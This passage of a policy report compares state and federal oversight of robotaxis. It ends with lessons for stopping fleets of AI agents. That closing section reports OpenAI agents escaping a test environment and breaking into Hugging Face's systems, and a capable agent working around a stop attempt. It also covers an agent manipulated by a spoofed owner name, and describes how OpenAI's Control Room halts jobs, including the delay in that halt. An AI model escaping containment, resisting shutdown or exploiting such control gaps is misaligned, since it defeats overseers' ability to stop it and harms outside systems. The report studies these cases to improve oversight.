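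The department can suspend an authorization immediately only for paperwork problems. It told Dallas that when it suspects a safety problem, it can demand updated documents within five days and suspend a company that doesn't send them. This might work if executives are reluctant to sign a new statement that a faulty car can obey traffic law. But once they sign it, the department must promptly lift the suspension.

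The department also reads SB 2807 as allowing it to restrict individual vehicles, but not a whole fleet at once. That makes sense for a broken sensor, but a software fault could affect every car. The department could presumably name every car, since it has a list of them, but a single order covering the company's software would be simpler and would include cars added later.

The public has been able to file safety complaints online since enforcement began, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). There seems to be no report that Texas had suspended or restricted a robotaxi company by early December.

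### The shooting on West Sixth Street

Shortly before 2 a.m. on March 1, 2026, a gunman opened fire near a bar in downtown Austin. Three victims died, police killed the gunman, and 15 other people were injured. About eight minutes after the first 911 call, a Waymo stopped across Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, The Austin Chronicle reported from a city hearing.

The car had been trying to make a U-turn (Axios, *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo*, 2026). The ambulance turned around and took another route. A police officer got into the Waymo, told the remote operator the car had to move, and drove it away after about a minute. Natario (2026) described a bystander's recording of the scene in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*.

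A longer obstruction followed at Sixth and Guadalupe, where firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances. Four or five Waymos lined up there with ambulances behind them. Police and firefighters signaled to the cars for several minutes, through several traffic light cycles, but the cars left only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff.

City officials said the blockage on Nueces Street didn't affect patient care. They also said Waymo had been slow to keep its cars out of the area, and that the zone it eventually applied was much smaller than the 1,000-foot radius the city expected. Waymo sent nobody to the hearing on April 29. It told the Chronicle that it had answered all questions about the event and given officials a confidential account that included planned improvements to its emergency procedures. Keeping the account confidential was a mistake, because fire departments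 in other cities could have learned from it.

The cars had failed to follow hand signals before. On October 19, 2024, during a weekend with a Formula 1 race and a major college football game, Austin police reported three incidents with Waymos. One drove past security near the stadium, another partly blocked an intersection and held up a bus under escort, and a third didn't respond to two uniformed officers who had their emergency lights and sirens on (Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024)). In October 2025, a Waymo drove into a fire scene, backed over a hose, and got stuck when the hose filled with water.

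At the April hearing, a police lieutenant said that officers had seen self-driving cars struggle with human traffic direction since July 2023, and that the cars obeyed traffic signals more than they obeyed officers. Waymo's cars also had trouble with responders in San Francisco, so the problem looks more like a weakness in the software than a consequence of Texas law. Texas lacks a rule requiring a human to get on the line quickly when the software fails.

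### Arizona and the order against Uber

Arizona welcomed self-driving cars earlier than most states. On March 1, 2018, Governor Doug Ducey issued Executive Order 2018-04, which allowed companies to operate cars with nobody inside if they first filed a written statement with the state's transportation department. The company had to acknowledge that its cars complied with federal law, could obey traffic law, would reach a minimal risk condition if the system failed, and had the required registration and insurance. The state relies on this self-certification and doesn't test the cars.

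On March 18, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The car's safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB later found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The new filing requirement didn't apply to this car because it had a person in the driver's seat.

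Uber paused its tests in every city. On March 26, Ducey wrote to Uber's chief executive that he had directed the transportation department to suspend the company's testing and operation of self-driving cars on Arizona's public roads. This was an early order to stop a whole fleet, five years before California suspended Cruise.

The cars were already off the road, so the order mainly meant that Uber could no longer decide when to return. It applied only to Uber, which was reasonable because Waymo and the other companies testing in Arizona used different software. But the governor acted by letter, and there was no permit procedure that set out what Uber had to prove. Uber closed its Arizona program that May, so the state never had to decide whether the repaired cars were safe.

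The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the factors that contributed to the crash. It recommended that the state make developers apply for permission to test and explain how they would manage inattentive drivers, and that the state have experts review the applications. When Arizona wrote its rules into statute in 2021, it kept self-certification for driverless cars.

The 2021 law, HB 2813, also requires a law enforcement interaction plan before a company operates without a driver. The plan must follow a protocol that the state police issued in May 2018. The plan gives officers instructions for contacting the company, recognizing whether the car is driving itself, and getting it off the road. The law sets no limit on how long the company can take to answer.

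### Other states

Nevada's rules for passenger service are closer to California's. Companies certify their vehicles to the state's DMV, but they also need a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority to charge for rides. The authority can therefore stop the service without first proving that a car is defective.

Florida's 2019 law and the 2017 laws of Georgia and Tennessee allow driverless cars without a special permit if they meet conditions such as insurance and the ability to reach a minimal risk condition. None of the three laws created a response-time rule like California's.

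The table compares the main state laws. Texas changed the most in 2026, when it went from requiring no authorization to requiring one.

| | California | Texas | Arizona | Nevada | Florida, Georgia and Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | DMV and CPUC permits | Authorization that the state must grant if the application is complete | No; company files a statement and plan | Self-certification, plus a permit for paid rides | No special permit |
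| Responder plan | Required, with detailed contents | Required | Required | Companies issue them | Not required by these laws |
| Response-time limit | 30 seconds to reach remote staff; two minutes to direct the fleet away from an area | None | None | None | None |
| Power to order a vehicle moved | Remote staff must be able to carry out an official's order | Ordinary police powers | Ordinary police powers | Ordinary police powers | Ordinary police powers |
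| Power to suspend | Immediate if there is an imminent hazard | After notice and a chance to fix the fault; immediate for missing paperwork | Order to stop if filings are missing; governor suspended Uber in 2018 | State can suspend the passenger permit | No robotaxi permit to suspend |
| Role for cities | Notices, geofencing messages and, from 2028, lawsuits | Traffic and parking enforcement; voluntary agreements | No permits | No permits | No permits; Florida and Tennessee bar local regulation |

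### Approval first or penalties later

Supporters of the Texas approach can argue that it lets services start sooner. Tesla, for example, already carries passengers without a driver in Texas but not in California. If robotaxis crash less than human drivers, as Waymo's record suggests, a long wait for permits also allows injuries that robotaxis would have prevented. This safety argument is much stronger for a company with Waymo's record than for one with only a few hundred thousand driverless miles.

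Companies also have their own reasons to fix problems, because a serious crash in one city can damage their business everywhere. Waymo's national freeway pause covered Austin without an order from Texas. But the pause came after California regulators stepped in, according to *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026), so Texas road crews benefited from a regulator in another state.

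Ordinary traffic law has been hard to enforce against robotaxis. Austin police can't hand a ticket to an empty car, so they file a complaint with the court. An investigation by the television station KXAN, cited in Guessing Headlights' *Austin Struggles to Hold Driverless Cars Accountable for Traffic Violations*, found that police had issued fewer than a dozen citations in three years despite hundreds of complaints. SB 2807 does clarify that a citation goes to the authorized company.

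Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) reports that a single behavior accounted for 77% of Waymo's tickets in Austin. Waymo can therefore learn from the tickets what to fix, even if the fines are trivial.

Critics want more control before cars reach the street. In an Austin American-Statesman article quoted in Off the Kuff's *More robotaxi safety issues* (2026), Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports said that a system that can't handle flashing lights and sirens in a crisis should be out of service until the company proves that it can. Taken literally, this rule would probably have grounded every US robotaxi fleet. It would be better to require each company to prove that it can clear a stopped car within a minute or two of a call, which its remote staff could do even when the software can't handle the situation.

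The critics have a stronger case about emergencies than about crashes. A fine or lawsuit months later can persuade a company to avoid the next collision, but it can't clear the way for a blocked ambulance. Texas could adopt California's 30-second and two-minute rules without adopting its permits, and companies that already comply in San Francisco would have little new to build.

Reason Foundation's *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026), testimony to a Texas Senate committee, argued in August that three months was too short to judge the new system. That is true of the program as a whole, but the legislature doesn't need more data to see that a dangerous fleet could keep driving for weeks during the suspension process.

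### What Austin's numbers can show

Austin keeps the most useful public record of robotaxi incidents in Texas. Its dashboard had 230 reports by early March 2026 and 248 by the time the Chronicle covered the April hearing. Robotaxis blocked traffic or ignored police in a quarter of the incidents reported between July 2023 and June 2026. Axios counted 172 complaints about Waymo since July 2024. The city classed 58 of them (33.7%) as safety issues.

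The City of Austin warns that it doesn't validate these reports and that they may not capture every event. ABC13's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) found only one collision on the dashboard for 2026, while the Statesman counted 113 crashes that Waymo had reported in Austin since June 2025. The periods differ, but not by enough to explain so large a gap.

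The crash counts can't be used to rank the companies either. The Statesman reported 24 crashes for Avride, 20 for Tesla and two for Zoox. In August 2025, Austin had more than 100 Waymos, about 40 Avride cars, and about 20 each from Tesla and Zoox, which would put Waymo and Tesla each at roughly one crash per car. But the fleets have grown since then, a car that carries passengers all day drives much farther than a test car, and the totals don't show who was at fault.

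Comparing Texas with California is even harder because Houston has no dashboard and San Francisco's fire department records different events from Austin's. Waymo also develops its software for all its cities, so a fix prompted by a regulator in one state can improve the numbers in another, and fewer crashes in Austin next year wouldn't show that Texas has the better law.

Response times would be a fairer test. Researchers could compare emergency calls about stalled Waymos in Austin and San Francisco from the same months, measuring how long responders waited for a person to respond and how long the car stayed in the way. If waits were consistently shorter in San Francisco, California's 30-second rule would be a likely reason, though researchers would have to account for differences in traffic and training. Neither state collects these times, so researchers would have to get them from the cities'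 dispatch records.

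## How NHTSA polices robotaxi behavior

A robotaxi company that needs little permission from Texas or Arizona is still regulated by NHTSA, which can get dangerous driving software fixed in every state at once. But NHTSA usually acts after the cars have driven badly on public roads, and it relies heavily on the company to show that a fix worked.

### No approval before service

Federal law doesn't require a manufacturer to get NHTSA's approval before it sells a car or puts one into service. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check the certification later. Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab in Austin on September 3, 2026, after certifying that the car, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met every standard that applied to it. NHTSA opened an audit the same day (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).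 NHTSA is examining, among other things, how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

Zoox applied for an exemption instead. NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption and withdraw it, so it has more power over Zoox than over Waymo or Tesla. It may not keep that power, because it is rewriting the standards for cars without manual controls and says in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that individual exemptions may then become unnecessary.

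NHTSA's existing standards cover things like brakes, lights and mirrors, not how well software drives. The agency has started to develop standards for automated driving, but the Vehicle Safety Act requires a standard to be objective, which in practice means a test that gives the same result whoever runs it. Engineers can write such a test for stopping distance, but it is much harder to write one for how a car responds to a firefighter waving it away from a hose. In the meantime, NHTSA polices driving mainly through its power over defects.

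### Why bad driving can be a defect

The Vehicle Safety Act's definition of a defect includes defects in "performance". Because a robotaxi's driving software is part of the vehicle, it can be defective if it drives badly, for example by passing a stopped school bus, even if no part has broken and the code runs exactly as its engineers wrote it. When a human driver passes a stopped school bus, the police deal with the driver, and the car isn't considered at fault.

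NHTSA applied this idea to Avride in May 2026, after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. It said the crashes involved the driving system's "competence" at tasks such as changing lanes. All 16 cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and only one crash caused an injury, a minor one, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software might change lanes without yielding. The monitors were supposed to catch such mistakes, but NHTSA reasonably treated the software as the problem.

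### From a crash report to a recall

Much of NHTSA's evidence comes from its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* explains that the companies named in the order must report crashes on public roads that involve automated driving systems. Since NHTSA amended the order in 2025, they have had five days to report a serious crash, such as one involving a pedestrian, and can report minor ones monthly. In 2023, Cruise had one day to send its first report. The longer deadline does little harm because the investigations that follow take months.

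A bigger weakness is that the order covers only crashes, so NHTSA has to learn about robotaxis blocking fire engines or illegally passing school buses from news reports, complaints or the companies.

It then has several ways to proceed:

| Step | What it does | Robotaxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Defect petition | Asks NHTSA to investigate; anyone can file one | Tesla, speeding in school zones (2026) |
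| Preliminary evaluation | Gathers data on a possible defect | Waymo, school buses (2025) |
| Audit query | Checks whether a company met its legal duties | Tesla, Cybercab certification (2026) |
| Recall | Commits the company to report and fix a defect | Avride, lane changes (2026) |
| Recall query | Checks whether a recall was adequate | Waymo, school buses (2026) |
| Consent order | Settles a case on terms that bind the company | Cruise, incomplete crash reports (2024) |

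Companies start most recalls themselves, often while NHTSA is investigating. If a company refuses, NHTSA can order a recall only after making an initial decision that a defect exists and hearing the company's arguments. The company can then challenge the order in court. A consent order avoids that challenge. Cruise's consent order included a plan to correct its reporting and at least two years of extra reports, as well as the $1.5 million penalty.

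A recall of ordinary cars starts a repair campaign, with letters to owners and visits to dealers. Waymo owns its cars and can update them all remotely, so it may have finished the repair before it files the recall. It still has to file, because fixing a safety defect doesn't remove the duty to report it. The filing puts the cause and the number of vehicles on the public record, and gives NHTSA a specific promise to check. The word "recall" can make the response sound more drastic than it is. Waymo kept its robotaxis on the road during its school bus recall, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas*.

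### The July 2026 letter on first responders

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. He described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). Morrison didn't name a company or a city, or give the number of incidents, so it is unclear whether he had in mind the ambulance that a Waymo blocked after the Austin shooting, or the gridlock in San Francisco four days before he wrote.

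Morrison rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". He called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. He seems to be preparing to treat the problem as a defect.

NHTSA could establish a safety defect more easily for some of the incidents than for others. Under the Vehicle Safety Act, a safety defect has to create an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. A car that ignores flares and drives into a fire scene could hit a firefighter, so that behavior fits the definition well. If a car blocks an ambulance, a patient could die without any accident, and the manufacturer could reasonably argue that the delay falls outside the law. Congress could remove the doubt by adding obstruction of emergency services to the definition.

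Morrison's demands were vague. He told companies to focus their resources on the problem immediately, and said NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. That deadline applied only to the meetings, though The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* presented it as a deadline for fixes. Morrison did not say what would count as an adequate fix or name a specific penalty, but he warned that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers against developers that failed to address significant safety concerns.

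Neither NHTSA nor the companies seem to have published what they discussed at the meetings or what the companies promised. NHTSA should have asked for written answers and released them, as Senator Markey did with his questions about remote assistance. A fire chief could then have compared a company's promises with what its cars did.

### Waymo and the school buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side. It passed close to students who were getting off, then passed the extended stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17 because of a single media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so investigators thought there had probably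 been other incidents.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school bus fault to a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on. Cruise's car had made a similar mistake in 2023, when it tried to clear the lane after a collision instead of staying where it was.

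Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. It decided on December 2 to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed its report eight days later. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault but no collisions.

Waymo repaired the software quickly, but the violations continued. Austin's school district told NHTSA that five more occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but that can't explain the violations in January 2026, when the district's total reached 24, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported. One of the January incidents was the remote assistant's error in Austin. Another,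 two days later, involved a bus on a special-needs route, according to the NTSB.

The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while students were traveling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to. NHTSA followed up with a formal request for data, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but did not order Waymo to stop in either the email or the request. Waymo was still driving while students traveled to school on the morning of January 12, and the district repeated its request that week.

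Pausing service for a few hours a day would have been a sensible precaution. It would have affected passengers in only one city, and Waymo could have resumed normal service once it had shown that the fix worked.

### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the school bus fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

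This doesn't show that the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose there were 10 violations in the two months before the fix and 15 in the ten months after it. Most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. The later incidents may also have had causes that the update couldn't have prevented, such as a remote assistant giving a car the wrong answer.

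NHTSA has kept the total number of Waymo school bus incidents it counted confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The public therefore can't tell whether "a majority" after the fix means 11 incidents out of 20 or 90 out of 100. Waymo has little reason to object to publishing the total if its cars have improved as much as it claims.

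Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches the violation. The first violation that Waymo linked to the fault was found through the company's own monitoring and didn't lead to a citation.

The number of violations per school bus encounter would be much better evidence. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars handled thousands of encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). At 2,000 a week, the fleet would have 4,000 encounters in two weeks. If a complete review of the recordings found no violations, NHTSA could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,300. With those figures, NHTSA could have known by early December 2025 whether a serious problem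 remained, but it opened the recall query nearly a year after the fix.

Waymo also said in December that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. This may well be true, since five human drivers passed the bus in the January 12 case. But NHTSA has to decide whether the software has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, and doing better than careless human drivers doesn't excuse a known fault that one update could remove from thousands of cars.

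### Construction zones and flooded roads

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six incidents in Phoenix on April 11 and 19 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned about closures. On May 18, 2026, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

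The cars had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. In the second case, the software made much the same kind of error as it had with school buses, moving for a good reason when there was a stronger reason not to.

This time, Waymo reported the defect before it had a remedy. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) dates Waymo's report to June 12. Waymo updated all 3,871 affected cars between June 16 and 29 and began returning to freeways on June 25. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority, and slow a car that might be inside one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

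Before the November incidents that led to the California DMV's freeway order, Waymo had twice returned its cars to freeways after making changes that were supposed to solve the problem. Federal law didn't require NHTSA or anyone else outside the company to confirm beforehand that either change worked.

A recall can also limit where the cars drive. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected flood water it might not be able to cross, and slowed down but didn't stop. That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes these restrictions as an interim remedy while the company develops a permanent one.

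Keeping cars off flood-prone roads first is safer than installing new software and waiting to see whether it works. It removes most of the danger even if nobody yet understands the fault, provided the company can predict which roads will flood. NHTSA should ask for similar limits whenever a defect could kill someone and there is still little evidence that a software fix works.

### Pedestrians and school zones

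On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal crash report on January 28, when the agency opened an investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. A car at 6 mph has about an eighth of the energy it has at 17 mph, so the braking probably helped keep the child's injuries minor. Waymo presented the braking as evidence that its system improves safety.

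NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared, which a quick reaction doesn't show. A careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars outside a school might have been driving at 10 mph and might have stopped in time. The agency is also looking at whether Waymo's cars obey speed limits around schools and at what the company did after the crash.

This case will be harder to decide than the school bus violations. State law specifies when a driver must stop for a school bus, but there is no precise legal measure of "appropriate caution" beside a parked SUV. If NHTSA concludes that 17 mph was too fast, other companies will probably want to slow their cars in similar places. An earlier investigation, opened in October 2023, examined whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. Cruise's recall dealt with what its cars did after a collision, so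 it offered little guidance on how cautiously a robotaxi should approach people.

In September 2026, a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. The agency began evaluating the petition on October 9, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). It has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation. By law, it must grant or deny a petition within 120 days of filing. Three videos are weak evidence about a fleet of about 1,000 cars, but Tesla should have speed and location data that could quickly show whether the cars are speeding in these zones.

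### Where federal enforcement falls short

NHTSA regulates manufacturers and their products, so it has no general power to order a robotaxi out of the way at an emergency scene. It also has no ready equivalent of the California DMV's power to suspend a permit immediately. It can press a company to take its cars off the road, but if the company refuses, the legal process takes time. The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving within days, while NHTSA took almost 13 months to go from its first school bus investigation to a formal review of whether the fix had worked. The comparison is a little unfair because NHTSA has to establish a defect in a product, while the DMV only has to find that a permit holder has created a hazard. That difference is a good argument for keeping the state permits.

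Defect law is also a poor fit for remote assistants. In March, Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance because companies' policies and the qualifications of their staff varied widely. NHTSA can't use a recall to fix an assistant's poor training, but it could treat software as defective if one wrong answer from an assistant can send a car past a stopped school bus. Targeting the software would be more useful than targeting the assistant, because people will always make some mistakes.

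The most practical improvement would be for NHTSA to ask for proof that a fix works before treating a recall as finished. Ahmed Banafa, a technology analyst at San Jose State University, asked ABC7 News whether Waymo would let a third party check its school bus fix. NHTSA could make such checks routine by requiring companies to report violation rates before and after an update and to let an independent reviewer see the underlying recordings.

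The California DMV can suspend cars under an open federal recall, which could give companies a strong reason to cooperate. But the DMV has little or no chance to use this power when a company installs an update before filing the recall. If NHTSA kept the recall open until the company showed that the update worked, the DMV could suspend the cars in the meantime.

### Federal bills and state rules

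If NHTSA has a safety standard for one aspect of a vehicle's performance, federal law generally bars states from enforcing a different standard for that aspect. NHTSA has no standard for how well software drives, so California has been free to write its own rules.

That could change without a new act of Congress. If NHTSA completes its standards for automated driving, companies could argue that those standards override California's requirement that driverless cars detect and respond to emergency vehicles. The state's 30-second limit for reaching remote staff would probably survive, because it governs how a company answers calls, not how its vehicles perform.

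California's Senate Judiciary Committee believed the SELF DRIVE Act would override all state and local rules for autonomous vehicles. If so, the bill would threaten the two-minute geofencing rule, the DMV's power to keep Waymo off freeways, and the technician rules due in 2028.

As of early December, Congress doesn't appear to have enacted that bill or H.R. 10033, the emergency-coordination bill that San Diego's city council backed. In July, Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), a law firm newsletter, predicted that attention would shift to the agencies' own rulemaking during the congressional recess. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

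Companies have a good case for one national standard on how the software drives, because making them pass 50 different tests of how the same software responds to a siren would be wasteful. The case is much weaker for emergency response, because NHTSA has no equivalent of California's 30-second rule. If Congress removed that rule before NHTSA wrote a replacement, a fire crew facing a stalled robotaxi could again be left on hold with no legal time limit. Congress could avoid this by overriding state rules only where a federal standard already covers the same behavior and by leaving permits and emergency duties to the states.

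## Lessons for shutting down fleets of AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks, such as booking a trip or paying a bill, with little human involvement. A company that runs agents for thousands of customers has a fleet, much as Waymo does. The agents share a model, so one fault can affect all of them, and outsiders depend on the company to stop them.

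*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares stopping AI agents with stopping escalators, chemical plants and trains. Anyone can press an escalator's stop button. Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because an abrupt stop can release toxic gas. A stopped train affects the trains behind it. Stopping an agent can involve all of these difficulties, and a capable agent may also work around the attempt to stop it.

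Perez left vehicle codes out of his survey of AI rules, and no one seems to have published a comparison of California's robotaxi rules with rules for agents. Any lesson for agents drawn from the robotaxi rules is therefore an inference.

Perez's study of 1,213 harmful AI incidents includes robotaxis. In 35 cases involving highly autonomous systems, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the means or authority to carry it out. The technical means were missing in 30 of these cases, which included 15 vehicles, eight robots and six software agents. Six cases are too few to show what usually goes wrong with agents. Perez also counts a Cruise car that pulled away from a San Francisco police officer in 2022 as a system resisting a stop. The car more likely misread the traffic stop, so the incident is weak evidence that machines evade shutdown.

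### Finding the company behind an agent

A firefighter can read the name on a robotaxi and call the company. AI agents have no such visible label, and the people they affect may see only a stream of requests to their website.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic and ask it to intervene.

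Hugging Face had to stop the agents itself. Gioino reported that San Francisco's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, made a similar complaint about robotaxis in March, saying that responders who moved them were becoming "default roadside assistance".

An agent could carry an identifier, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests including in incident reports. The identifier is the closest equivalent to a license plate, but a careless or dishonest operator could leave it off, and two copies of an agent could carry the same one.

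Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an AI agent to a customer's account without relying on the agent to identify itself. An authority, such as a police agency or a website's abuse team, puts a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it, then asks AI companies to search their records for that text within a short period. The company that finds it can identify the account and warn or suspend the customer. In tests, simple codes worked almost perfectly when the customer wasn't trying to avoid detection, and the researchers developed subtler signals for customers who were. The method doesn't cover agents whose models run entirely on the customer's own computers.

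An outsider usually needs to know which company runs the agent, not which customer it is working for. The company could keep the customer's name private until a court or investigator had legal grounds to request it.

### Who can demand a stop

An agent company could easily copy California's 30-second rule by staffing a phone line around the clock, but it would also need a faster way to stop agents, because an agent can send thousands of messages in 30 seconds. A verified stop request should pause the agent automatically, and a person should then decide whether it can continue.

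Requests to stop agents need verification because strangers can abuse them. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. Requests should therefore go to the company instead of the agent. Banks and hospitals could enroll in advance, as California officials can for geofencing messages, and smaller organizations could use the phone line.

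California firefighters can have a robotaxi immobilized or moved, but a business affected by someone else's AI agent generally has no similar right. It could be given a narrow right to make a company's agents stop using the business's systems. A mistaken request would still inconvenience some customers, but it wouldn't interrupt the agents' work elsewhere. Only a public authority should be able to order an agent to stop everywhere.

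### One agent, one activity or the whole fleet

A stop order for AI agents could cover particular websites or tools, as one for robotaxis can cover particular roads. A hospital whose booking system was failing could ask a company to keep all its agents off the system for two hours, much as a fire captain can close a street to robotaxis. A regulator could stop a fleet from making payments but let it keep answering questions, just as the DMV barred Waymo from freeways but not city streets.

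A partial shutdown order works only if the company can tell what it covers. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Waymo, by contrast, could use its maps to obey the freeway order. Regulators should find out which distinctions a company can make before they need to issue an order.

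Waymo also controls its cars more completely than many AI companies control the agents that use their models. One company may run the model while a customer runs the program that turns its output into actions, on servers that belong to a third company. Perez identifies at least six places to stop such a system, none of them sufficient alone:

- If the company stops the model, instructions it has already issued may still take effect.
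- If the customer cuts off one tool, the program may find another.
- If the server's owner shuts it down, someone can start the program elsewhere.

The robotaxi precedent fits best when one company runs both the model and the program. Even then, the company has to deal with copies. A firefighter can keep a robotaxi from moving by chocking its wheels, but closing one agent's session does little if ten copies are doing the same task. A stop order should therefore cover the task and the account, including any copies the customer starts later.

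### An agent halted between two payments

Suppose a customer asks an agent to move $8,000 from her savings account to a checking account at another bank, then use the money to pay a tax bill due that day. The effect of halting the agent depends on when it is halted.

| When the halt takes effect | Where the money is | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent orders the transfer | Savings account | Tell the customer that her tax is unpaid |
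| After the order, before the money arrives | Between the banks | Ask the first bank whether it can cancel, or wait |
| After the money arrives | Checking account | Decide whether to pay the tax |
| After the agent pays the tax | Tax authority | Nothing, unless the payment was wrong |

In the second and third rows, the agent has stopped but the tax is still due. If the agent is restarted, a new copy without a record of the first transfer might move another $8,000.

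The right response also depends on the reason for the halt. If the company stopped its whole fleet over an unrelated fault, a person should probably finish the tax payment. If a criminal may have changed the payment details, the money should stay where it is until someone has spoken to the customer. An agent company that handled every halt the same way could choose the wrong response, as Cruise's software did after one of its cars hit a pedestrian in 2023.

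A robotaxi in a minimal risk condition is at least stationary, but the customer may still come to further harm after an agent stops. In this example, a reasonable safe state would require the company to know which steps are complete and which are pending, and to have a person responsible for the pending ones.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* recommends "rollbacks", ways to cancel or reverse what an agent has done, and gives mistaken financial transactions as an example. Rollbacks are easiest within the company's own systems. Restoring the agent to an earlier state wouldn't bring back the $8,000, which the bank would have to agree to return. The company also can't take back a message that someone has already read.

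It would be safer to prevent the problem. Kröger and Brettin would perhaps keep cars off roads where a fallback stop is too dangerous. Similarly, a company should not let an agent start two linked payments unless a person or another system can complete or reverse them without the agent.

### OpenAI's 35-second stop

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to public release. One is a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes this system, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job.

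凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how OpenAI stops a job. A monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job may continue and refuses the request. Temporarily stored permissions delay the refusal, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

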